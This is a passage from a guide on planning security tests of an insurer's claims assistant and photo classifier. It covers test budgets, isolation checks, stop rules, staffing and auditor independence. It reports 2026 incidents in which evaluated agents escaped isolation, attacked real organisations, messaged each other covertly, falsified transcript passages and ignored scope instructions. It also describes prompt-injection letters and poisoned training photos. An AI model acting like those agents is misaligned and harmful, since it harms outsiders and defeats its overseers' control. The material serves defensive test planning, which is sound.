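The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science treats it as an open question which items evaluators with few resources should prioritise. For the insurer, a sensible order starts with the cuts that damage the conclusion least:

| Cut | GPU-hours freed | Effect on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Run the query attack only on photos that survive the gradient attack | 9.7, if 70% fall early | Same combined rate; no separate rate for the query attack |
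| Run each fixed letter 3 times instead of 10 | 35 | Somewhat wider margin |
| Reduce the adaptive attack from 200 scenarios to 150 | 167 | Margin grows from 4.2 to 4.8 points; the search may miss the best wording |
| Make 100 attempts on each of the 150 scenarios instead of 200 | 250 | The assistant looks safer; the result covers only 100 attempts |

The final test on 250 claims and the test on ordinary letters should stay off this list. Together they take 31 hours, and the insurer can't apply its pass marks for the assistant without them. The reserve should also stay off the list, because without it, a crash on day 9 would mean losing whichever test was running.

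The testers should choose at random which scenarios to drop, before they see any results. If they choose during the test, they may drop the slowest scenarios, which could be the long letters that the assistant handles worst.

The plan should also contain the wording for whatever the testers leave out, so that nobody can mistake a missing test for a passed one:

> The testers reduced the adaptive attack to 200 of the 300 scenarios, drawn at random before testing, with 200 attempts on each. All 300 would have taken 1,000 GPU-hours, and the budget for all tests was 768. The result doesn't cover attackers who make more than 200 attempts on a scenario. The testers also didn't retrain the classifier leaving out each of the five suspect data sources in turn, which would have taken 300 GPU-hours, so the results don't show whether any of these sources contains poisoned photos.

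## Controlling the risks that testing creates

The adaptive attack consists of 40,000 attempts to make the assistant draft a payment that nobody owes. If 1% succeed, the assistant will produce 400 improper drafts. If the test ran on the live system and clerks missed one improper draft in ten, 40 would be paid. At €5,000 each, the insurer would lose €200,000.

The clerks protect the insurer in ordinary use. The plan also needs controls that protect the insurer, its customers and outsiders from the test, such as a dummy bank that accepts payment orders but sends no money. These should be separate from the controls used in ordinary operation. If the testers rely on the payment tool's account limit to keep money safe while they test that limit, any flaw they find in it will lose real money.

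A control that limits harm during testing can make the system look more secure than it is. Suppose a letter containing injected instructions makes the assistant try to send a customer's details to an outside address, and the staging firewall blocks the connection. No data leaks, but the testers should still count the attack on the assistant as successful.

### The insurer's risk register

A risk register lists what could go wrong during the test and who is responsible for each risk. The insurer's could start with five entries:

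| Risk | Preventive control | How failure would show | Stop rule | Recovery | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A test sends a real payment | Staging uses a dummy bank and holds no live payment keys | Hourly search of live payments for test claims and test accounts | One match stops all letter tests | Ask the bank to recall the payment; replace the keys | Finance IT |
| Tests interrupt the live service | Separate model server; cap on calls to shared suppliers | Slow responses or failed uploads on the live portal | Response time stays at twice the normal level for 5 minutes | End test traffic; restart the service; process delayed claims | IT operations |
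| Customers' data leak | Invented customers in letters; real photos stay in an encrypted store | Invented marker records turn up outside the store; unusual outgoing transfers | One real customer's details in the wrong place | Close access; trace copies; tell the privacy officer | Claims data manager |
| Poisoned test data enter retraining | Reserved claim numbers that the training export rejects | Search of every new training set for those numbers | One match stops retraining | Delete the records; restore the earlier dataset and model | Lead developer |
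| An agent reaches outside systems | No route out except to listed addresses | Alert on every other connection attempt | One such connection succeeds, or an alert stays unexplained for 30 minutes | Cut the network; save logs; warn the other system's owner; rebuild | Security team |

Testing on a separate staging copy can still interrupt the live service, because both copies use the same text-recognition supplier, whose contract allows 60 calls a minute. The adaptive attack makes 40 calls a minute, so if customers' letters need 30 at busy times, some of their uploads will fail. Saving the text of unchanged pages cuts the attack's calls to about 4 a minute.

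The reserved claim numbers work better than hashes for keeping test photos out of the retraining data, because the portal compresses photos, which changes their hashes. If 1,000 altered test photos entered the training data labelled as genuine, they would equal 25 years of missed forgeries at 40 a year.

An agent is a language model that carries out a series of actions through software tools. The insurer's assistant is a limited agent, because it can only look up documents and draft payments. The testers' own attack program may be more capable if it uses a language model to write letters and decide what to try next. The last row of the register applies to both.

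### Three planning assumptions that failed in 2026

In July and August 2026, three organisations with far more testing experience than the insurer reported that agents had acted against outsiders during security tests. All three were measuring how well language models can attack computers and had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to see their full ability.

At OpenAI, the agents had no direct internet access, but they could all reach an internal software-installation service that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, between 11 and 13 July. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the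 attack. The planners had assumed that a system without its own internet connection was isolated. OpenAI has since removed the software service from that environment, restricted outgoing connections, and put high-risk tests behind two separate layers of network isolation.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had tests run in an environment supplied by an outside firm, Irregular. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the two companies misunderstood each other about internet access. The models were told they had no access, but they did, and they broke into the systems of three organisations. Neither company had checked every possible connection beforehand. Anthropic then expanded its monitoring and began checking its suppliers more rigorously. It also introduced new rules for third-party testers, according to ITPro's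 *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a simulated hacking exercise with seven models. In 10 of them, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. It had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and didn't review that judgement quickly enough as models improved. By 1 October it had tightened network controls, begun monitoring tests as they ran and changed how it designs them, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous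 capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing.

Most of this evidence comes from the organisations themselves. Wijk and colleagues, from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and read the agents' messages and reasoning, but they didn't investigate how OpenAI detected the incident or what it planned to fix. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. The causes each organisation gives are plausible, but outsiders have confirmed only some of them.

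These rates can't be used to estimate how often the insurer's assistant would misbehave. Agents misbehaved in 8% of AISI's runs but in only 6 of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed. AISI gave every agent internet access, while most of Anthropic's agents had none. AISI's runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The insurer's assistant reads claim letters and doesn't have a hacking agent's tools or task.

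The problem of finding rare events does carry over. If one run in 10,000 did something dangerous, the insurer's 40,000 runs would include about four such events on average, and at least one 98% of the time. If there were four, testers who read 1,000 random transcripts would have only a 10% chance of seeing any of them. Anthropic's earliest incident dates from April, but the company found it in July, when it reviewed its old transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. Rep. Casar's office objected, in a letter from the US House of Representatives, that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The register therefore relies on automatic alerts for payments and network connections.

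Those alerts need records that the agent can't change. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had falsified small passages. OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed had affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. The two findings may concern different records. The insurer doesn't have to resolve this if it records network traffic and payment orders on a machine that neither the assistant nor the attack program can write to.

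### Instructions and impossible tasks

The easiest precaution is to tell the agent what it may not touch. AISI hadn't specifically told its agents to leave outsiders alone. Anthropic suggested in July that stating the scope clearly would probably have kept its models off the internet. In early experiments at OpenAI, the instructions and software used in its public products reduced attacks on infrastructure more than a hundredfold.

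Later findings make it risky to depend on this. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports on analyses that AISI and Anthropic published on 23 October. Anthropic's Mythos 5, the model responsible for 17 of AISI's 19 cases, continued its attack even when told that the target was a real person unrelated to the test. When Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The replays started partway through an attempt that had already gone wrong, so 83% is not the rate for ordinary runs.

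In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model's training. By the time eSecurity Planet published *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*, Anthropic was also blaming the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. The insurer should write the limits into the agent's instructions and design the isolation to hold even if the agent ignores them.

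Impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed in their unauthorised messages. Agents allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join in. In some of AISI's runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't succeed without going beyond its task, although agents misbehaved in some correctly configured runs too.

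Before the main test, the insurer's testers should therefore confirm that each task has a permitted route to success. Some tasks won't have one, because an attack on a secure assistant should fail. For those tasks, the testers should allow the attack program to report failure and limit it to a fixed number of attempts, so that the attack budget also limits the danger. Anthropic has since added a deliberately misconfigured task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. The insurer could similarly run its attack program for an hour on a scenario that can't succeed and see what it tries.

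### Isolation against realism

AISI had good reason to allow internet access, since human attackers have it and a model without it may look less capable than it is. The insurer's choice is easier because its assistant can't browse the web in live use. Isolating the staging copy makes the test less realistic only where the live system exchanges data with third parties.

The dummy bank limits the assessment very little, since the bank's own system is outside the scope. Replacing the text-recognition service with saved answers limits it more, because the testers can replay old pages exactly but can't see how the service reads a new kind of hidden text. A reasonable compromise is to send new pages through a gateway that connects only to the service's supplier, and to use saved answers for the rest.

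Realistic details can cause harm too. In one of Anthropic's tests, the fictional target company shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real company. Invented bank accounts create a similar risk for the insurer, because an account number realistic enough for the assistant to accept may belong to a stranger. The testers should use accounts the insurer has opened for the test, and web addresses ending in ".test", which nobody can register on the public internet.

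The safeguards under test should normally stay on, because the insurer's pass marks apply to the assistant with its filters. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI switched safeguards off to find out what the models could do without them. If the testers also want to know how much the filters contribute, they can run a smaller test without them, with the gateway to the supplier closed.

### Proving isolation before the first run

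A statement that the environment is offline isn't enough, because both Anthropic and its partner believed that theirs was. The insurer needs a test with a known right answer:

1. The security team lists every system that the test environment can reach, then every system that those can reach, until each route ends inside the boundary or at a permitted address. At OpenAI, this would have shown the software service's own internet connection.
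2. The team sets up a harmless machine outside the boundary that records every visit, and visits it from an ordinary office computer. Without this step, an empty record might only mean that the machine is switched off.
3. A tester works inside the environment with the same account and tools as the assistant and tries to reach that machine, both directly and through each listed service. Every attempt should fail and trigger an alert. The tester then repeats this from the attack program's account.
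4. Someone opens a temporary route on purpose. The visit should now appear in the record and stop the test. The team notes how many minutes pass before the last test process ends.
5. The team closes the route and repeats step 3. If an outside firm supplies the environment, both sides do this separately and exchange their logs.

Step 3 is short enough to repeat every morning and after every settings change. Step 4 is easy to skip, but it is the only step that tests whether the alarm and the stop work together.

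Passing these checks shows only that the routes somebody thought of are closed. OpenAI's agents exploited flaws that nobody had known about, and checks like these would probably have missed them. The environment therefore needs a second barrier that doesn't depend on the first. If each barrier has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.01%. If one administrator's password controls both barriers, that chance could be close to 1%.

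The team can also limit what an escaped agent could use. Staging should contain dummy accounts with no rights elsewhere and passwords that expire each night. At OpenAI, many tests shared one set of credentials for the software service, and agents used them to leave each other messages. Giving each run its own account would also let the insurer cancel one account without stopping the other runs.

### Rules of engagement

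The rules of engagement are the written permissions and limits under which testers may act. Each system's owner has to sign for that system. The head of claims can't authorise an attack on the text-recognition supplier's system, and that supplier can't authorise one on the cloud company whose computers it rents. The insurer should ask each company for permission in writing, or keep a dated copy of its published testing policy. The insurer should also check the base model's licence, which may restrict attacks even when the model runs on the insurer's own server.

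A permission should state the accounts, dates and methods that it covers. "Security testing in May" could mean sending 40 scans or 400,000. The insurer's rules might include this passage:

> The testers may send letters and photos to the staging portal at any hour. They may send the text-recognition service up to 10 pages a minute, under its written consent of 20 April. They may read settings on the live system but not change them. They may not contact anyone under a false name, put test material on a public site, or use a password they find. These limits apply to any program the testers run. Anyone who sees a test affect another system phones the security desk immediately, and the desk tells that system's owner within four hours, including at weekends.

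The notification deadline matters because the people affected may not know about the incident. Anthropic identified all three of its incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the organisations the following Monday. The two it reached had noticed nothing, and it was still trying to contact the third when it published its account. The plan should include telephone numbers for evenings and weekends, and a draft notice with blanks for the facts.

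Some notices go to people who never agreed to take part. AISI had to inform GitHub, which hosts the software project, and the users whom the agent had contacted. If a test exposes customers' data, the GDPR generally requires the insurer to tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. A supplier's contract may set a shorter deadline, and the plan should record whichever comes first.

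### Stopping and restarting

A stop rule is a condition, set in advance, that halts testing because of danger. It is separate from the rules for ending a test early once the result is clear.

OpenAI's timeline shows why the condition has to be definite. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents. Staff traced it to the security test and advised that the run didn't need to stop. The agents' activity made the software service unavailable on 4 July, and responders then found that the agents had gained administrator rights. The company closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. Agents reached the internet again the next day, and the break-in at Hugging Face began on 11 July.

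An internal team had also noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders handling the July outage didn't know how significant that was. In *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Axios interprets the report as evidence that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. That seems fair, although the warnings were harder to connect at the time than in hindsight.

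Under OpenAI's new rule, staff who receive one of the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June somebody needed a reason to stop the run. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers an alert.

The insurer has enough GPU time to follow the same rule. A two-hour pause on four GPUs uses 8 GPU-hours, so the reserve of 192 would cover 24 false alarms if nothing else went wrong. The greater danger is that people get used to false alarms. If the pilot produces 20 a day, the testers should correct the alarm before the main test rather than raise the limit to three hours, which would only hide the problem.

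OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. But the company had improved its detection of such behaviour using what it learned from the incident, so this doesn't show how well the monitoring would catch something new.

The plan should also set conditions for restarting tests after a halt. The team should know the cause, have tested the fix, and have repeated the isolation check, and the risk's owner should agree in writing. If the team can't find the cause, it can still run tests that don't use the affected part. For example, a problem with the payment tool needn't delay the photo tests. The plan should name who may halt testing and who may restart it.

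### Recovery, test data and attack material

Before the first run, IT operations makes a backup of the staging system and stores it where no test account can write. A backup made after an intrusion may contain whatever the intruder left. The team should also restore the backup once to find out whether it works and how long restoring takes. If restoring takes six hours, each serious failure loses the team 24 GPU-hours.

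During an incident, the team copies the logs and storage before it rebuilds anything, because rebuilding would erase the evidence. It then replaces every password and key that the agent could have read. Rebuilding from the clean backup is usually safer than deleting what looks suspicious. OpenAI's responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems from scratch. On 19 July, agents in a separate test had regained administrator access using material that earlier agents left behind.

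The same risk exists after a test even if the test caused no incident. If injected letters stay in the retrieval store, a later version of the assistant may read them during ordinary work. They would also spoil the next assessment, because its runs would no longer start from the same state.

The insurer has to keep some attack material, since it needs the letters to retest a corrected assistant. But a letter that works is also valuable to a fraudster, so the plan should settle what happens to each kind of material:

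| Material | After the test |
|---|---|
| Real photos copied for testing | Delete within 30 days, including copies on GPU servers and testers' laptops |
| Letters that worked | Keep encrypted, with access for two named people, until the fixed assistant has passed a retest and the next yearly test is over |
| Copied classifier and any deliberately poisoned model | Delete when the report is final; keep the settings needed to make them again |
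| Dummy accounts, keys and temporary routes | Close on the last day of testing |
| Case numbers, hashes, results and alert logs | Keep with the plan, without customers' details |

Copies of test data also end up where nobody planned to keep them. The text-recognition supplier may keep scans, and a grader run by another company may keep drafts. The contracts should set how long these companies can keep the material and forbid them from training on it. Removing one photo from a backup is often impractical, so the plan gives each backup's expiry date.

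The testers can check the deletion with the invented marker records from the risk register. Before testing, they add 20 invented customers to the real ones. After the deletion, someone who didn't carry it out searches the servers, logs and shared folders for the 20 names. If one turns up in a forgotten folder, real customers' photos are probably there too. The search won't find copies in which a program has removed or changed the names, so the testers should also include a few marked photos and compare images as well as text.

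## Staffing, independence, approval and changes to the plan

The search for leftover test data is more reliable if someone other than the person who deleted the data does it. The same conflict of interest arises throughout an assessment. A tester grading his own attacks may count doubtful cases as successes, while a developer may count them as failures. The plan therefore assigns each task to a named person and specifies which tasks the same person may not do.

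### Eight roles

Published guidance mostly doesn't specify which roles a team needs. The Sichuan cybersecurity association (四川省网络空间安全协会) wants team members to have relevant skills and experience but doesn't list the skills. *Operationalizing AI Guidance* (Crichton, Reddy and Ji, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, draws on more than 1,200 resources. It links each step to the teams likely to carry it out but isn't meant to prescribe roles.

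Smith and colleagues more specifically want experts in machine learning and in attacks on it who also understand the system and the field it is used in. Few people know both gradient attacks and claims handling, so the insurer will probably have to pair a tester with a claims clerk.

| Role | Skill needed | Keep separate from |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Can turn risks into tests and explain what a result leaves open | The person who approves the plan |
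| Machine learning tester | Can adapt attacks to the classifier and the assistant, and calculate sample sizes | The grader and the models' developers |
| Conventional security tester | Can attack file uploads, access rights and network barriers | The administrators of those systems |
| Data and privacy specialist | Can trace and mask records, and judge the legal basis for using them | The testers who want the data |
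| Domain expert | Knows which payments are proper and which damage looks real | The grader of any case she wrote |
| System operator | Can fix versions, restore backups and spot trouble in the live service | Whoever keeps the test logs |
| Grader | Can apply the counting rules in the same way on the last day as on the first | Anyone who wrote the case or built the model |
| Person with authority to halt | Understands the alerts and can cut off a test at once | The lead, whose schedule suffers when tests stop |

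Six people can fill these eight roles. The lead can also be the machine learning tester, and the system operator can have the authority to halt. Two claims clerks can be both domain experts and graders if each grades only letters the other wrote. The other two people are the conventional security tester and the data specialist, who can also keep the logs.

One person with the authority to halt the tests cannot cover the whole run. The GPUs run for 240 hours, and someone who works eight hours a day is present for only 80 of them. The insurer also needs either two deputies with the same authority or software that stops the tests at night when nobody answers an alert.

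### How grading hours change the design

The adaptive attack alone produces 40,000 transcripts. At 5 minutes each, reading them all would take 3,333 hours, so the clerks have to choose:

| What the clerks check | Transcripts | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| A random 2% | 800 | 67 |
| Every flagged success, if the automatic grader flags 10% | 4,000 | 333 |
| One flagged success per scenario | At most 200 | At most 17 |

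Checking every flagged success would take one clerk about 42 eight-hour days. If the insurer can spare two clerks for five hours a day during the eight days of testing, it has 80 hours. The clerks could check every flagged success in that time if the insurer cut the attack from 200 attempts per scenario to 48, but that would make the assistant look safer than it is. It is better to keep all 200 attempts and check fewer transcripts.

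One real success shows that an attack broke a scenario, so the 17 hours can be enough, but only if the flagged successes are usually real. A grader with 95% specificity would wrongly flag about 10 of 200 failed attempts in each scenario. Even if no attack succeeded, the clerks would have 2,000 false alarms to clear, which would take 167 hours.

The testers can avoid most of this work if every injected instruction names a test account and a fixed amount, which software can check. They can put attacks that need human judgement in a separate set, small enough for the clerks to read in full.

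The clerks still need to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, because checking the flagged ones can't reveal successes the software missed. If they read 800 of the 36,000 and find no success, the 95% upper bound is about 0.37%, or 135 missed successes. Reading only 400 saves 33 hours but doubles the bound to about 270. Both bounds are somewhat optimistic, because transcripts from the same scenario resemble each other.

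The smaller sample would take 33 of the 80 hours, and checking one success per scenario would take 17. Another 17 could go to a trial in which both clerks grade the same 100 drafts without seeing each other's verdicts. They should do this during the pilot, while the team can still clarify any rule they disagree about. The remaining 13 hours would be enough to read about 160 drafts from the test on ordinary letters. The clerks would read only the drafts that differ from the handling recorded in advance.

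### Internal, external and mixed teams

| Team | Access | Knowledge | Cost | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Has accounts and can question the developers | Knows the system but may share the developers' assumptions | Salaries and delayed work | Colleagues want to launch |
| External | Needs contracts and an account for each system | Has seen other systems fail but must learn this one | Fees and learning time | Wants the next contract |
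| Mixed | Insiders arrange it | Has both kinds if the two groups talk | Fees and staff time | Depends on who grades and signs |

If an outside team spends its first three days learning how letters reach the assistant, 288 GPU-hours may go unused, so the insurer should schedule that learning before the 10 days begin. A mixed team probably suits the insurer best, with insiders running the systems and explaining the filters. The outsiders should choose the scenarios, keep the held-back cases and sign the results, because those tasks affect the verdict most.

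The right team also depends on the stage of the work. In a worked example, 四川省网络空间安全协会 takes the assessors from the development team during development and invites a third party before release. The example is in a non-binding annex, so it isn't a requirement. The arrangement is still sensible, because developers benefit from finding flaws quickly while they are building the model but may want it to pass when release is near. However, the annex doesn't define "third party", so a firm whose fee depended on a good result would qualify.

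### What Illinois requires of auditors

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets stricter conditions for the largest AI developers. A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents. The auditor's report must describe the methods used, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it.

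The insurer could put the same conditions into its contract with an outside team. These conditions don't remove every conflict of interest, because the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. The Act's list of definitions doesn't include "financial interest", so it is unclear whether the rule excludes a firm that gets most of its income from one client.

The law doesn't bind the insurer, because it requires audits only of developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. But National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* predicts that the law will change supplier contracts and the checks that buyers make. If the supplier of the assistant's base model meets those thresholds, the insurer will be able to read a redacted audit report.

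The insurer would learn little about claim letters from that report. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit confirms that a company complies with its own standards. Those standards concern catastrophes, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, so a supplier could pass the audit even if its model followed every instruction hidden in an invoice.

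Industry groups objected to the audits for another reason. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (WTOP News, 2026) quotes TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, as fearing that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations". The objection has some merit because an auditor must decide whether a developer has "substantially" complied. The insurer can reduce this problem by giving its outside team numerical pass marks and written counting rules.

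Developers may also forbid auditors from taking notes or removing copies. If the insurer's supplier sets similar terms, the testers should at least obtain the right to keep case numbers and counts, because nobody can recompute the rates without them.

The governor signed the Act on 6 July 2026. The audit duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Congress could still change this. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the House in July, would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers. An outline that one of its sponsors released on 19 November would let stronger state laws stand, but the full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A Washington panel was still debating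 the issue on 1 December, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

An independent auditor may still be bad at the work. California's AB 1405 tries to address this with a register of AI auditors. A register can help the insurer find candidates, but a listing alone wouldn't show that a firm can adapt an attack to the insurer's filters. A one-day trial would be better evidence. The insurer could give each candidate an old version of the assistant with a known flaw and see who finds the flaw.

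Anthropic and OpenAI committed in 2026 to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company. These evaluators could apply an outsider's judgement to internal material. Like the researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they might read agents' reasoning, which an outsider testing the public product would never see. Their independence depends on who pays them, what they may read, and whether they can publish without permission. The insurer could do this on a small scale by having an outside tester work with its own team for the 10 days, with a fixed fee and the right to report directly to the person who approves the plan.

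### Checking the plan before approval

The approver should be somebody who will answer for the losses if the system fails, such as the insurer's finance director. She checks that the plan links every risk to an asset, a test, a pass mark, a safeguard and a person. Suppose she receives this short plan:

> The team will test the classifier (file hash recorded) and version 5 of the assistant on the staging copy, which uses a dummy bank. It will edit 1,000 altered photos, of which at most 10% may pass as genuine. It will send 300 letters with injected instructions and report how many succeed. The assistant must not reveal other customers' details. The team will spend 100 GPU-hours trying to copy the assistant. The lead developer will run the tests and grade the results. The head of claims may halt testing.

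It seems reasonable on a quick reading. The gaps appear when she enters it in a table that starts from the insurer's four main risks:

| Risk | Asset | Test | Pass mark | Safeguard | Person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered photo passes as genuine | Classifier; threshold not recorded | 1,000 photos; number of submissions missing | 10%; no limit for honest photos | Nothing keeps test photos out of retraining | No adjuster to check that the damage looks real |
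| Letter produces an improper draft | Assistant; prompt and filters not recorded | 300 letters; number of copies missing | Missing | Dummy bank | Developer grades his own model |
| Assistant reveals another customer's details | Assistant; retrieval store missing | Missing | No disclosures | No invented customers | Developer grades his own model |
| Fraudsters copy the classifier | Classifier | Missing | Missing | No rule for deleting the copy | Missing |

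The missing pass mark for letters is the most serious gap, because improper payments are the insurer's most expensive risk. Disclosures have a strict pass mark but no test, so the assistant can't fail on them. The plan omits copying of the classifier, which the approver would notice only by starting from the list of risks. She should then work backwards from the tests to the risks. The 100 GPU-hours for copying the assistant address no listed risk, and they would be enough for 30 more scenarios in the adaptive attack.

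For each gap, the team either adds what is missing or records an exclusion and the reason for it. The approver should also ask the head of claims to stop a trial run by telephone. The Illinois General Assembly has auditors assess whether developers have both designated and empowered the senior staff responsible for their internal controls, and a name in a plan shows only that someone has been designated.

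The approver then signs a dated copy and stores it where the testers can't edit it. Later, anyone can compare what the team did with what she approved.

### Changes and deviations

Some changes to the plan are unavoidable in 10 days of testing. A change needs new approval if it could affect whether the system passes or whom the tests could harm. The lead can decide on other changes, because waiting a day for a signature can waste 96 GPU-hours. The approver needs a deputy for days when she is away.

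| Change | Who decides | What happens to the results |
|---|---|---|
| New version of a model, system prompt, filter or threshold | Approver | Earlier results apply only to the old version |
| New pass mark or counting rule | Approver | The team reports the result under both the old and new rules |
| New outside connection or live account | Approver, security team and that system's owner | Testing waits for a new isolation check |
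| More attempts than the attack budget allows | Approver | The team reports the extra successes separately |
| Replacement grader | Lead, or the approver if the person built the model | The new grader regrades a sample of earlier cases |
| Different order of tests | Lead | No effect if the tests don't influence each other |

Suppose the developers release version 6 of the assistant on day 4, when the testers have finished 80 of the 200 adaptive scenarios. The attack succeeded in 12 of those 80, or 15%. On version 6, it succeeds in 6 of the remaining 120, or 5%. Combining the results gives 18 of 200, or 9%, which is not the attack's success rate on either version.

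Running all 200 scenarios on version 6 would take 267 extra GPU-hours, more than the whole reserve of 192. The approver could accept 120 scenarios and a wider margin, or postpone version 6 until the next assessment. Whichever she chooses, the testers record the deviation, meaning any departure from the approved plan:

> **Deviation 3, 4 June, 10:20.** The plan specified version 5 of the assistant for all 200 scenarios. The developers released version 6 after the team had tested 80 scenarios and already knew that 12 had succeeded. The finance director approved the use of version 6 for the remaining 120. The team had put the scenarios in random order before testing. The report will give the results for each version separately. At a 10% success rate, the margin of error for version 6 is 5.4 percentage points instead of the planned 4.2.

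The entry states what the team already knew because people are more likely to change a plan when the results are bad. Each restart of the final test gives a weak assistant another chance to pass by luck, although a new version after a bad result is often a real improvement. An assistant with a 5% chance of passing each try has a 23% chance of passing at least one of five independent tries. The plan should therefore limit restarts and require new held-back claims for each.

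If someone halts a dangerous test, the team can write the entry afterwards.

The insurer also needs a rule for updates after the assessment. 四川省网络空间安全协会 requires a full test before anyone updates a generative model. For classifiers, it requires verification of the update package, a way to roll back, and a record of the changes. The insurer should test both models, because retraining can weaken its classifier too. A full external assessment after every quarterly retraining of the assistant would be expensive. Internal staff could instead rerun the fixed set of letters each quarter and bring in the outside team once a year, or sooner if the base model changes or results on the fixed set get worse.

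The Illinois General Assembly requires developers to keep the unredacted audit report while a model is deployed and for five years afterwards. The insurer could keep its signed plan, deviation log and results for the same period, since a dispute over a payment may begin long after version 6 is retired.
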